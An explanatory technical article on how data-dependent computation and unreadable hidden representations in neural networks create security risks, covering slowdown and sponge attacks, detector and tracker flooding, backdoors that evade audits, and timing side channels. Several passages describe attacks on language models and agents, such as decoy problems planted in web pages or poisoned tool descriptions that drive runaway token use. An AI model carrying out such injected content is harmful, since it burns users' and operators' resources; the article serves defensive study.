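# Security risks of data-dependent computation and opaque hidden representations in neural networks

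## Data-dependent computation and hidden representations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In many networks, the input determines how much arithmetic the computer does and which parts of the network it uses. This is called data-dependent computation. Networks also hold their intermediate results in long lists of numbers, called hidden representations, that people cannot read directly. Attackers can exploit these properties to run up a service's costs, learn what someone else typed, or plant behaviour that an inspection fails to find.

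### Layers, weights, activations and tokens

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies and adds them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the resulting vector on. Weights are numbers learned during training, and in ordinary use they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers a layer computes from a particular input. A hidden representation is a vector of activations.

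Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begin by turning each token into a vector. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describe a transformer layer as adding two results to each token's vector. One comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. The other comes from a feed-forward block (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling,

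h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the sum of the first two terms.

Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that the French company Mistral presented in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), is small by current standards but still produces many activations. It has 32 layers, and each token's vector holds 4,096 numbers, according to *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026). Counting only the vectors between layers, the model produces about 131,000 activations for a single token and 131 million for a prompt of a thousand tokens.

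### Networks that do the same work every time, and networks that do not

*Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gave the field its standard distinction between static and dynamic networks. A static network runs the same operations with the same weights on every input, while a dynamic network adapts its structure or weights to the input as it runs. The usual aim is to save computation. A shallow network can recognise an easy photograph, so running all the layers of a deep one on it wastes energy.

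Their definition includes ordinary attention, which makes it too broad for security purposes. Given a text of T tokens, full attention computes a score for every pair of positions, T × T in all, and then mixes the tokens' vectors in proportion to the scores. Changing the words changes the scores and therefore the result, but the amount of computation depends only on T.

People who describe a model as "dynamic" often blur this difference, and Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, measured what it amounts to. They trained transformers with a controller that rescales each layer's contribution for each token. The controller's output varied with the input, but every layer still ran, and the model was 30.8% slower than a plain one. In the smaller models, putting one fixed number per layer in place of the controller kept 98.7% of its advantage over a single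 number for the whole network. A second, public model did depend heavily on its input-specific coefficients, and it too ran every layer. So an attacker who can shift such coefficients gains no hold on the operation count. (Time on the clock is a looser matter, since memory traffic can make it vary even when the count is fixed.)

The designs that do change the amount, path or duration of work fall into a handful of kinds.

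Early exit adds small classifiers at intermediate layers. Once one of them is confident enough, the network returns its prediction without running the deeper layers. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) points out that developers usually set the confidence threshold on a small validation set and assume that later inputs will resemble it, an assumption that an attacker's inputs can violate. Layer skipping is more flexible. A gate in front of a layer outputs 0 or 1, and when it outputs 0, the vector bypasses the layer unchanged.

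In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds several parallel subnetworks, called experts. A router multiplies the token's vector by a small weight matrix to get one score per expert. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and their outputs are added together in proportion to their scores. Mixtral uses two of eight experts for each token, so the amount of arithmetic per token is roughly constant, but the experts used vary from token to token. Some experts may receive many more tokens than others, which can affect how long a batch takes. Mixture-of-experts is now the normal design for large open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Raschka's running comparison, *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro with 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active for each token, or 3.7%, and Mistral Large 4 with 5.2%.

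Output length is the most familiar example of data-dependent computation. A language model generates one token, appends it to the text, and runs again until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit. The number of runs, which determines most of the total computation, depends on what the model writes.

Serving software adds further variation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, accepting some and rejecting the rest. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it is generated faster. Caching keeps results from earlier tokens, and sometimes from earlier requests that began with the same words, so a repeated opening takes less computation than a new one.

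Finally, a network can send its vectors through the same layers more than once. Raschka's list includes Inkling 2 Mini, which has 3.4 billion distinct active parameters but uses 5.4 billion per token because its middle layers repeat. Repetition is data-dependent only when the number of passes varies with the input, as it does when a model has a halting rule that uses a running score to determine when to stop. Han and colleagues trace such rules back to recurrent networks.

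Data-dependent computation interests attackers because a request can cause much more work than it appears to need. A service can detect a long prompt and charge for it or refuse it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) singles out the harder case, in which an input of ordinary size triggers far more internal work than similar inputs. Filters that count requests or measure their size let such inputs through.

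### Why testing cannot cover every path

Conventional software testers sometimes try to exercise every branch of a program. Mixtral's configuration shows how far out of reach that is for a mixture-of-experts model. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possibilities in one layer. If each of the 32 layers can choose independently, the number of routes open to a single token is

28³² ≈ 2 × 10⁴⁶.

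That number is for one token. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for a whole text, where the exponent is the number of layers times the number of tokens. Ten tokens allow about 10⁴⁶³ combinations.

These figures are upper limits, and models use far fewer paths in practice. In the Apple study *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted only the top-scoring expert in each layer. By that count, a model with 24 layers of 16 experts has about 10²⁹ possible paths, but a typical large training run has only about 10¹³ tokens, so training can use almost none of the paths. They found that tokens cluster by type, with some paths handling mostly punctuation and others people's names or verbs of speech. They also identified the most frequent paths early in training and used only those for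 the rest of training. Average accuracy on their benchmarks was 48.9% with 500 paths and 46.2% with 10, compared with 48.7% with no restriction.

Testing a few hundred routes thoroughly may cover most of what ordinary users type, but it helps much less against an adversary, who can search for inputs unlike ordinary text. The number of routes is not a direct measure of danger, because many routes may be unreachable by any text, and two routes that differ in a single expert may compute almost the same thing. Even a network with one fixed path has more possible inputs than anyone can try. With conditional routing, whole parts of the network, with their own weights, may also go unused throughout a test.

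### Why hidden representations are hard to read

An auditor who stops a model halfway through its computation might find that the 1,207th number in a vector is 3.1. The model's files contain no description of what that number represents, and finding out is hard for three separate reasons.

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many of the numbers in a hidden representation, and usually no single number represents it. Barez and colleagues add that no operation singles out individual positions in the vectors between transformer layers. One could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the weights to match, which would change every number but leave the computation the same, so an individual position need not mean anything in particular.

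Conversely, one number takes part in many concepts. The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than its vector has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the hidden vector as a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each f is the strength of one feature (say, "this text is in French"), each w is that feature's direction, and d exceeds the number of dimensions. In such a space the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others.

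*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are represented by vectors of length 1, placed 120 degrees apart, and each colour is read by projecting the stored vector onto that colour's direction. If only red is present, the reading is 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue, so replacing negative readings with zero gives the exact answer. If red and green are both present, each has a reading of ½, which is the right pair at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and no colour can be read. The scheme works as long as few features are active together, which is roughly true of language, since most topics are absent from most sentences.

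How much an auditor recovers therefore depends on the reading tool. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension. As the features grow rarer, a tool that can set negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear tool leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. An auditor who finds little trace of a concept with a linear tool therefore can't conclude that the concept is missing.

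Whether large language models use superposition is still an open question. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts that Elhage and colleagues built toy networks that demonstrably use it, and that the idea has older roots in the mathematics of compressed sensing. But Barez and colleagues consider it a hypothesis for large models. Researchers widely observe single units that respond to several unrelated things, but these are weak evidence for superposition because they also appear when perfectly separate directions don't line up with the coordinate axes. Someone trying to read the vector faces much the same problem in either case.

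Directions have no labels, so even after isolating one, a researcher still has to work out what it means by seeing which inputs activate it and what changes when they strengthen or remove it. Some directions may not match any concept that people have a word for.

### Auditing source code and auditing weights

Source code has variable names, comments and explicit branches. If a programmer hides a rule that grants access whenever the password equals a secret constant, that rule appears in the code as a comparison. Reviewers sometimes miss such comparisons, and a skilled author can disguise them, but tools can list every branch.

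The code that runs a neural network is short, consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, and can be identical for a clean model and a tampered one. The difference is in the weights, and no single weight need correspond to a rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them. Auditors therefore fall back on testing behaviour, which can confirm that a model does something but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot verify that it never will. Two models can give the same answers on a test set through quite different internal computations, and a backdoor exploits this by staying dormant until its trigger appears.

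Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like, which no one can do with a brain. The difficulty is interpreting the activations. This matters all the more because, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes, widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography, and defences are largely ones that appear to work in practice.

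*Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019), from the small Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, was an early attempt to put representations at the centre of machine learning security. It sorts known attacks into six categories, according to whether the attacker manipulates or extracts something and whether the target is the input, the training data or the model. It then proposes, as a working hypothesis, that control over input, output and hidden representations is essential to understanding those attacks. It reasons that networks learn irrelevant variation together with the useful signal, and that an attacker can exploit this entanglement, for example by adding faint noise that makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The article reports no experiment that tested the hypothesis. Its call for attention to tampered models has held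 up, and came when the literature held few examples. But none of the attacks it describes aims to increase computation or delay, so data-dependent computation needs separate treatment.

### Security goals, attackers and access

Security engineers usually distinguish three goals: availability, integrity and confidentiality. NIST defines an attack on availability as deliberate interference with other people's timely and reliable access to a system. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the adversary wants. An attack on confidentiality, which machine-learning researchers tend to call "privacy", causes restricted information to leak.

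Data-dependent computation chiefly threatens availability, through slowdown attacks, and confidentiality, because the time a reply takes can reveal its contents. Opaque hidden representations chiefly threaten integrity, because they can conceal planted behaviour. They also threaten confidentiality, because a program may be able to reconstruct the input from a vector that no person can read. The effects can also combine, as when a tampered model keeps its accuracy but needs more computation. Gu and colleagues, in the latency survey, warn that a monitor that checks only the quality of answers may miss such an attack.

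Who can do what depends on where the attacker stands.

| Attacker | Controls or observes | Usual access to the model | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own inputs and the replies | Black-box, or white-box if the weights are public | Availability, integrity |
| Network observer | Timing and size of encrypted packets | None | Confidentiality |
| Fellow tenant on the same servers | Own requests and the delays they meet | Black-box | Confidentiality, availability |
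| Model supplier | Weights, training data, sometimes code | White-box | Integrity, availability |

Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access means also seeing its weights and activations, and grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. NIST uses these terms to describe what an attacker knows, and its white-box attacker also knows the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies them to outside evaluators and proposes three levels that pair each kind of access with a matching amount of background information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like training data, source code and logs.

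Defenders often have less access to a model than attackers do. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, and that two organisations had under a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with black-box access cannot see any of the hidden vectors, and the developer largely decides how much more access they get. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including an attacker, can inspect all of its hidden vectors, though the download may not include the training data that might explain how the model acquired a given behaviour.

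## Inputs that force a network to do more work

A slowdown attack uses an input or a tampered model to make inference take far more time, energy or computation than normal. How much an attacker can gain depends on what varies with the input: the number of layers that run, the number of nonzero activations, the number of objects a detector proposes, or the number of tokens a language model generates.

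### Early exit

For an early-exit network, Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, give the usual stopping rule as

f(x) = fᵢ(x), if Cᵢ(x) ≥ τᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is the prediction of the i-th intermediate classifier (exit i), Cᵢ(x) is the confidence in that prediction, and τᵢ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Confidence usually means the highest probability that the exit assigns to any class. Some networks use entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, and stop when it is low enough. Others use patience, and stop once several exits in a row agree.

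Suppose a network has three exits that cost 1, 2 and 4 units of computation, and that 70%, 20% and 10% of ordinary inputs leave at each. The average cost is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5 units.

An attacker who drives every input to the last exit raises the average computation per input from 1.5 to 4 units, about 2.7 times as much. No input can use more, because running the whole network takes 4 units. If only one request in ten is hostile, the average rises to 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.75 units, an increase of 17%. The attacker can only eliminate the savings from early exits, which matters most to an operator who bought hardware for the average case.

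Ordinary adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, are bad at slowing early-exit networks. They tend to make the network confidently wrong, and high confidence triggers an exit. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, measured this with a score called efficacy, which is near 1 when most inputs leave very early and 0 when none do. One standard attack on an image classifier cut its accuracy from 89% to 10% but raised efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. Haque and Yang also found that such attacks do not slow early-exit networks much. On a harder set of images, however, more than 40% of the altered inputs in their black-box tests left at least two exits later than before.

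A slowdown attack therefore needs a different objective, which is to keep every intermediate prediction uncertain. In the version of Hong and colleagues, the attacker looks for a small change v to the input that minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + v), u),

where u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and L measures how far a prediction lies from it. A uniform prediction has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so it fails both tests at every exit.

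### Four attacks, 2020 to 2023

ILFO, the earliest of these attacks, targeted networks that skip layers or other parts. In *ILFO*, Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) used the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for energy use and searched for image noise that switched the skipped parts back on. The search also penalised large changes so that the image still looked the same, according to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025). ILFO restored up to 100% of the computation that the networks had saved. *GradAuto*, which presents a stronger attack of the same kind, reports that ILFO restored more than 80% on SkipNet, a well-known layer-skipping design.

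Hong and colleagues' DeepSloth attack reduced efficacy on small photographs from 0.77–0.89 to 0.01–0.06 in three networks. It also sharply reduced accuracy, but a variant that pushed the networks slightly towards the right answer kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02. That variant is more worrying for an operator who monitors only accuracy.

They also tested a split deployment, in which a small device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends uncertain images to a cloud server. Normally the device sent 5% of the images in one collection and 67% in a harder one, with average delays of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack it sent nearly all the images from both collections, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds for each. That is 22 times normal for the first collection but only 1.5 times for the second, where the early exit normally saved little time. The paper's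 headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times is the ratio of the victim's added delay to the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends on each image.

A real obstacle for the attacker is that finding a good perturbation takes several passes through the model, which requires more computation than the attack forces on the victim. A single reusable perturbation avoids this, but it lowered efficacy by only 3% to 21%. Attacks prepared on one model and used on another had uneven results. One transfer cut efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but the same transfer in the opposite direction barely worked.

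Two 2023 papers moved the idea to text, using versions of BERT, a very small language model by current standards. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented SAME, an attack that changes at most a tenth of the words. One part of its objective pushes predictions towards uniform, to defeat entropy rules, and another pushes each exit to disagree with the one before it, to defeat patience rules. SAME also puts more weight on layers the input has not yet reached, since delaying an exit already passed gains nothing. On average, it removed about 80% of the savings from exiting early. In a test on film reviews, one model ran 2.4 times as fast as its full-depth version before the attack and 1.1 times as fast afterwards.

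*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) presents WAFFLE, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms until the exits become uncertain. In one sentence, changing only "He" to "Her" carried the input past all 11 early exits. In 84 of 100 successful texts examined, the subject no longer agreed with the verb. The exit mechanism that saved the most computation also lost the most efficacy, which fell from 0.50 to 0.05 on one task. WAFFLE transferred fairly well between copies of the same architecture, but it lowered efficacy by only 0.01 to 0.02 between BERT and a related model.

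Adversarial training, the standard defence, in which developers add attacked inputs to the training data, did not adequately defend against DeepSloth or WAFFLE. On images, the trained networks kept an efficacy of about 0.32 under attack, compared with 0.01 without the training. But on clean images their efficacy fell from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, and their accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. Training on DeepSloth's own images gave a better balance of speed but weaker resistance to ordinary misclassification attacks. On text, Coalson and colleagues found that the attack could no longer slow the trained models because they had almost stopped using their early exits and were already slow on clean input, with an efficacy of about 0.04.

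Later work has improved on this without removing the trade-off. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues describe a form of adversarial training for BERT that uses randomly swapped words and requires less computation. It brought the average exit of attacked inputs from layer 11.5 back to about layer 6, which is normal, but reduced accuracy on clean text by 8 to 18 percentage points. Meanwhile, attackers have begun targeting other kinds of conditional computation. DeSparsify, for example, targets vision transformers that discard uninformative pieces of an image. It makes them keep every piece, which raises the operation count by 44% to 100% and leaves the prediction unchanged.

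### Activation sparsity

Many activations are exactly zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces this saving. Sponge examples are inputs designed to maximise energy use and delay.

Gu and colleagues report that these inputs increased energy use and delay in language models by about 30 times, and slowed a cloud translation service's response from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The original study attributed the language-model results mainly to the number of tokens the model processes and generates, and only partly to fewer zero activations. On image classifiers, a later study measured an energy increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results.

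The small effect is expected. *Energy-Latency Attacks* points out that an attacker can at most stop the hardware from skipping any zeros, so the attack adds little work if a network's activations are already mostly non-zero. Ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, so the attack may barely change their energy use.

Spiking networks are a better target because their units send pulses, and the work grows with the number of pulses. Gu and colleagues include results from Raptis and Stratigopoulos, who raised the operation count by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while leaving at least 98% of predictions unchanged. On one of their datasets, each input took about four minutes to prepare on a data-centre processor, which is too long for a live stream. A single reusable mask avoided preparing each input separately but raised the operation count by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24.

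An attacker who can tamper with training does not need to craft inputs. In sponge poisoning, an attacker who controls 5% to 15% of the training updates produces a model that uses up to 1.57 times as much energy on every input as a normally trained model, with accuracy within three percentage points of that model's. Those figures come from a chip simulator.

### Candidate boxes in object detectors

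Object detectors draw boxes around the things in an image. Many first propose far more boxes than they need, then remove the extras with a step called non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the remaining boxes. In the worst case it compares every box with every other, so ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times as many comparisons.

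Attackers exploit this by adding faint patterns that make the detector propose thousands of phantom boxes. Gu and colleagues report that one such attack, Groundswell, raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the total delay from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With a stealthier setting, it still found 64% of them, and the delay was 24 milliseconds.

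These attacks may not work well outside the laboratory. Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four of them on 15 detectors and found that the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same detector family. Their measurements of suppression time on a graphics processor implied that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a delay limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. These results cover only one detector family, but they are a strong reason to distrust the largest published numbers.

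Trackers, which follow objects from frame to frame, are more exposed because phantom objects can accumulate across frames. A typical tracker compares each new detection with every object it is already following, and it keeps unmatched objects for a while in case they reappear. In one measurement, an attack called SlowTrack increased the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds.

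Attacks can still slow systems that use newer detectors without non-maximum suppression. An attack called TrackFlood, tested against three such detectors, left their running time unchanged but slowed the tracker that processes their output. Small perturbations increased total delay by 9% to 47%, though the system still met every 33-millisecond deadline. Perturbations four times as large slowed one configuration by a factor of 13.5 and made it miss every deadline.

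### Output length in language models, reasoning models and agents

Text generation has by far the largest gap between normal and maximum computation, because every extra token requires another pass through the network. An attacker who delays the end marker can multiply the work without lengthening the prompt.

In an early example from machine translation, the NMTSloth attack increased processing time on an ordinary processor by between 85% and 3,153% by changing one character or token, according to Gu and colleagues. Much of that range came from how the models were configured. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal sentence needs. When an attack pushes the output to the limit, the reported slowdown is roughly the limit divided by the normal output length, so halving the limit halves the reported slowdown.

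Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. An attack called OverThink exploits this by planting decoy problems in web pages and other public text that an application feeds to the model. The model solves the decoys and then gives the user a correct answer with no sign of the attack. The model used up to 46 times the normal number of reasoning tokens when the attacker wrote one decoy to work in any context, and up to 7.8 times when the decoy was fitted to a particular context. The person who pays for the tokens may have done nothing unusual.

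ExtendAttack had a smaller effect, lengthening the responses of OpenAI's o3 by more than 2.5 times. ReasoningBomb produced an average of 18,759 tokens per query. Its headline ratio of 286.7 compares the output with the attacker's own short prompt, and the increase over ordinary queries was six to seven times.

Agents call tools and other models in a loop, so one input can trigger many generations. In the attack *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attacker edits only the text that describes a tool. Agents that read the description still complete the task, but they make long chains of tool calls that use more than 60,000 tokens and up to 658 times the usual cost per query. Another attack targets the guardrail, a model that checks requests for safety, and makes it use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. Several agents may share one guardrail, so a single poisoned document can delay them all.

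### How far one mechanism explains these attacks

Gu and colleagues propose a common explanation, which they call intermediate-work amplification. At some point inside the system, a stage receives more objects, tokens or steps than a harmless input of the same visible size would produce. They measure it as

AF = M(x_adv) / median M(x₀),

where M is any cost, such as boxes, tokens, milliseconds or joules, and the median runs over ordinary inputs x₀ matched for task, length and hardware. The matching separates these attacks from simply flooding a server or sending it an enormous file.

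The explanation fits detectors, trackers and text generation well. Each produces items that can be counted, has a stage where computation grows with the number of items, and lets an operator limit that number before the stage begins. The explanation also shows why the remedy depends little on how the attack is delivered. A crafted prompt, poisoned training data and a flipped bit in the weights can all suppress a language model's end marker, and the same token limit stops all three.

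Other cases fit less well. With early exit, the count is the number of layers that run, which already has a fixed maximum. With activation sparsity, the count is the number of non-zero activations, and capping it would change the vectors and perhaps the answer. Overloading one expert in a mixture-of-experts model need not add any arithmetic, since it can put the usual amount on a single device. Gu and colleagues exclude timing leaks, where an observer learns something from how long a computation takes even though nobody has inflated it, and attacks that make a robot freeze without computing more.

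Knowing the mechanism these attacks share is also not enough to predict how severe one will be. An attack can increase the work done by the hypothetical early-exit network above by a factor of at most 2.7, whereas attacks on agents have increased it by a factor of several hundred. Knowing the mechanism is most useful for deciding where to put a limit.

### When a slower model becomes a failed system

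A model that takes ten times as long may cause no trouble, and one that takes twice as long may bring a service down. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for the first step. If one stage normally accounts for a fraction f of the total time, and an attack makes that stage A times slower, the whole system becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower, provided the stages run one after another and nothing else changes. With a normal total time T and a deadline D, the system misses the deadline only if

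A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

Suppose a car's camera system normally needs 50 milliseconds, has a deadline of 100, and spends a tenth of its time on tracking. The threshold is 1 + (2 − 1)/0.1 = 11. An attack that makes tracking ten times slower raises the total to 95 milliseconds, which still meets the deadline. If the system normally needed 90 milliseconds, the threshold would be about 2.1.

The published measurements show how different the two numbers can be.

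| Attack | Increase inside the system | Increase in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Groundswell | 188 times as many candidate boxes | 2.7 times for the whole detector |
| SlowTrack | 454 times the tracking time | 28 times for the whole camera pipeline |
| GateDrain | 2.2 times the demand on a cloud server | 2.3 to 12.8 times for the slowest 1% of other users' requests |

The SlowTrack figures are averages from the original study. They imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's time. The measurement above, in which tracking became about 43 times slower, was made on different equipment.

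GateDrain attacks a system that answers easy inputs on a device and sends uncertain ones to a shared cloud model. It makes nearly every input look uncertain, so more requests queue for the cloud model. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time a request spends in the system is the service time divided by 1 − u, where u is the share of time that the server is busy. When the server is busy 45% of the time, a request takes 1.8 service times on average. Doubling the load to 90% raises that to 10, so requests take more than five times as long for everyone, including users who never sent an unusual request.

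Once a system reaches a timeout or fills its buffer, the failure changes from delay to cut-off answers or lost data. In one test of a chain of models with realistic buffers and confidence checks, the operator had to choose between letting throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second and discarding 96.7% of the data.

The harm from a late result depends on what the system does next. In simulated driving, SlowTrack led to a crash in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. If the car were programmed to stop safely when its camera data arrives late, many of those crashes might become unwanted stops, which are still failures but much less dangerous.

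### Cleaning inputs and limiting work

One defence tries to remove the attack from the input. Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct sentences that WAFFLE had altered, using 50 samples from each of two tasks. The average exit fell from 11.5 to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other, and accuracy recovered by 12 and 24 points, respectively. The grammar checker Grammarly made almost no difference. The ChatGPT result suggests that correcting the input can weaken the attack, but running a large conversational model on every sentence takes much more computation than the early exits could save.

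JPEG compression and similar filters can erase faint perturbations from images with little computation. They have worked against several attacks whose designers did not expect them. When attackers planned for them in tests on GateDrain, all twelve filters failed and the device again sent at least 99.8% of inputs to the cloud. A decoy problem written in plain English also contains nothing obvious for a filter to remove. Detectors have done badly against these decoys as well. ReasoningBomb got past three detectors more than 98% of the time.

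Another approach is a work budget, a fixed cap on the amount of work that may enter a compute-intensive stage. The cap applies to every input, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. Gu and colleagues stress that it must come before that stage.

In non-maximum suppression, a cap on output does not necessarily cap the work. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the maximum number of detections returned by a widely used detector package from 300 to 10. Under four attacks, the number of boxes dropped from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal 5. But the software applies this setting after suppression has finished, so if 19,000 candidates go in, it still processes all 19,000 and then discards most of the results. The setting limits how many new boxes the tracker receives per frame, but does not reduce the work of suppression. A program could stop as soon as it had kept ten boxes, which would make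 a cap on output nearly equivalent to a cap on work, but common implementations do not. In text generation the two caps are already equivalent, because each output token takes one step of work.

Limiting the number of detections does not fully protect the next stage either. SlowTrack still worked when the detector was limited to 500 detections per frame, because the tracker kept old phantoms and added new ones. TrackShield, a defence inside the tracker, caps the number of objects that enter each comparison. This cap alone cut tracking time under attack from 140 to 12.6 milliseconds. With extra steps that delete likely phantoms, tracking time fell to 6.3 milliseconds and missed deadlines fell from 100% to 0.7%. TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy under attack, and its evaluation did not include an attacker who had adapted to it.

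The operator of an early-exit network can provide enough hardware for every input to use the full network. This makes attacks that prevent early exits harmless, but gives up much of the benefit of exiting early. The operator can instead force an answer from an earlier layer when the system is busy, which leads to more mistakes.

Any budget tight enough to limit an attack also worsens service for honest users. A limit of ten objects suits simple photographs but would drop real pedestrians in a crowded street. In a test of TrackFlood, the cap that brought delay back to 1.01 times normal admitted only 42% of the genuine detections from one detector. When an attacker used many fake identities, a defence against GateDrain cut the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. To do this, it rejected 52.1% of legitimate cloud requests from users who had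 not logged in, up from 2.8%, and accuracy across all ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

Reasoning models are the hardest to limit because nobody knows in advance how many steps a difficult question needs. A low token limit cuts off answers to the hardest problems, and a high one lets an attacker force a lot of extra computation. Asking the model to be brief or training it to reason in fewer steps loses fewer answers. One such method shortened solutions to school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Both approaches reduce average token use, but only a limit enforced by the serving software guarantees a maximum.

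Even a strict limit protects only the stage it applies to. When researchers added TrackShield to a tracker that also recognises objects by appearance, the recognition step ran before the cap applied and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking under attack. An attacker can also stay just below each limit and still overload the system as a whole. Gu and colleagues found no defence that anyone had shown to work from the first stage of a system to its final outcome.

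## Leaks through response time and network traffic

Limits on computation stop a request from running for too long, but requests within the limit still take different amounts of time. Someone who measures those times, or the sizes of the packets that carry a reply, can learn about another person's private input without breaking any encryption. Security researchers call such a by-product of computation a side channel.

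### From a time difference to a leak

Akinsanya and Brennan, in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (2024), treat a network as a function that takes a private input x and produces two things,

F(x) = (y, o),

where y is the answer and o lists everything an outsider can observe, such as running time, memory use or the number of packets. A side channel exists if an observer can use o to separate at least two non-overlapping groups of inputs. Whether that is possible depends partly on the observer's instruments. A program on the same processor can detect a gap of a few microseconds that would vanish in the ordinary jitter of the internet.

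Many separations are harmless. If the photographs that leave a network at its first exit differ from the rest in no way that anyone cares about, knowing the exit is worthless. The danger arises when the groups line up with a private attribute a, such as a diagnosis, so that seeing o changes its probability:

P(a | o) ≠ P(a).

Suppose a clinic uses an early-exit network to check photographs of moles, and 10% of the moles are malignant. Suppose also that 80% of malignant images and 20% of benign ones exit late. Out of 1,000 images, 80 of the 100 malignant ones and 180 of the 900 benign ones exit late. An eavesdropper who sees a late answer can therefore calculate

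P(malignant | late) = 80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

A late answer raises the probability of malignancy from 10% to 31%, and an early one lowers it to 20/740, or 2.7%. Timing the same image again would remove some network noise but would not raise the probability above 31%, because the image would exit late every time.

The example also shows why published success rates need careful interpretation. If half the images were malignant, as in a balanced test set, a late answer would mean malignancy 80% of the time. In the clinic, "benign" remains the best guess even after a late answer. An eavesdropper who always guesses "benign" is right 90% of the time, and measuring response times can't improve on that, so a score that counts correct guesses would show no leak. Yet the chance of malignancy is 2.7% after an early answer and 31% after a late one, a difference that would matter to an insurer.

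### Timing adaptive networks

Akinsanya and Brennan tested six image classifiers that adjust how much computation they do for each input. Two use early exits, two pass difficult images to larger sub-networks, and two skip layers. The four datasets contained images of everyday objects in 10 classes, everyday objects in 100 classes, skin moles, and faces labelled by age group.

Their attacker is another customer of the same service, on the same local network as the victim. This person cannot read the encrypted traffic but can see when a request leaves and when the answer returns. The attacker first sends the service images with known attributes and records a timing profile,

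T = (t₁, a₁), …, (t_k, a_k),

which pairs each response time with the attribute of the image. A small neural network, the attack model, then learns to predict the attribute from the time. Finally, the attacker sorts the times into clusters, because some ranges of times may give away much more than others.

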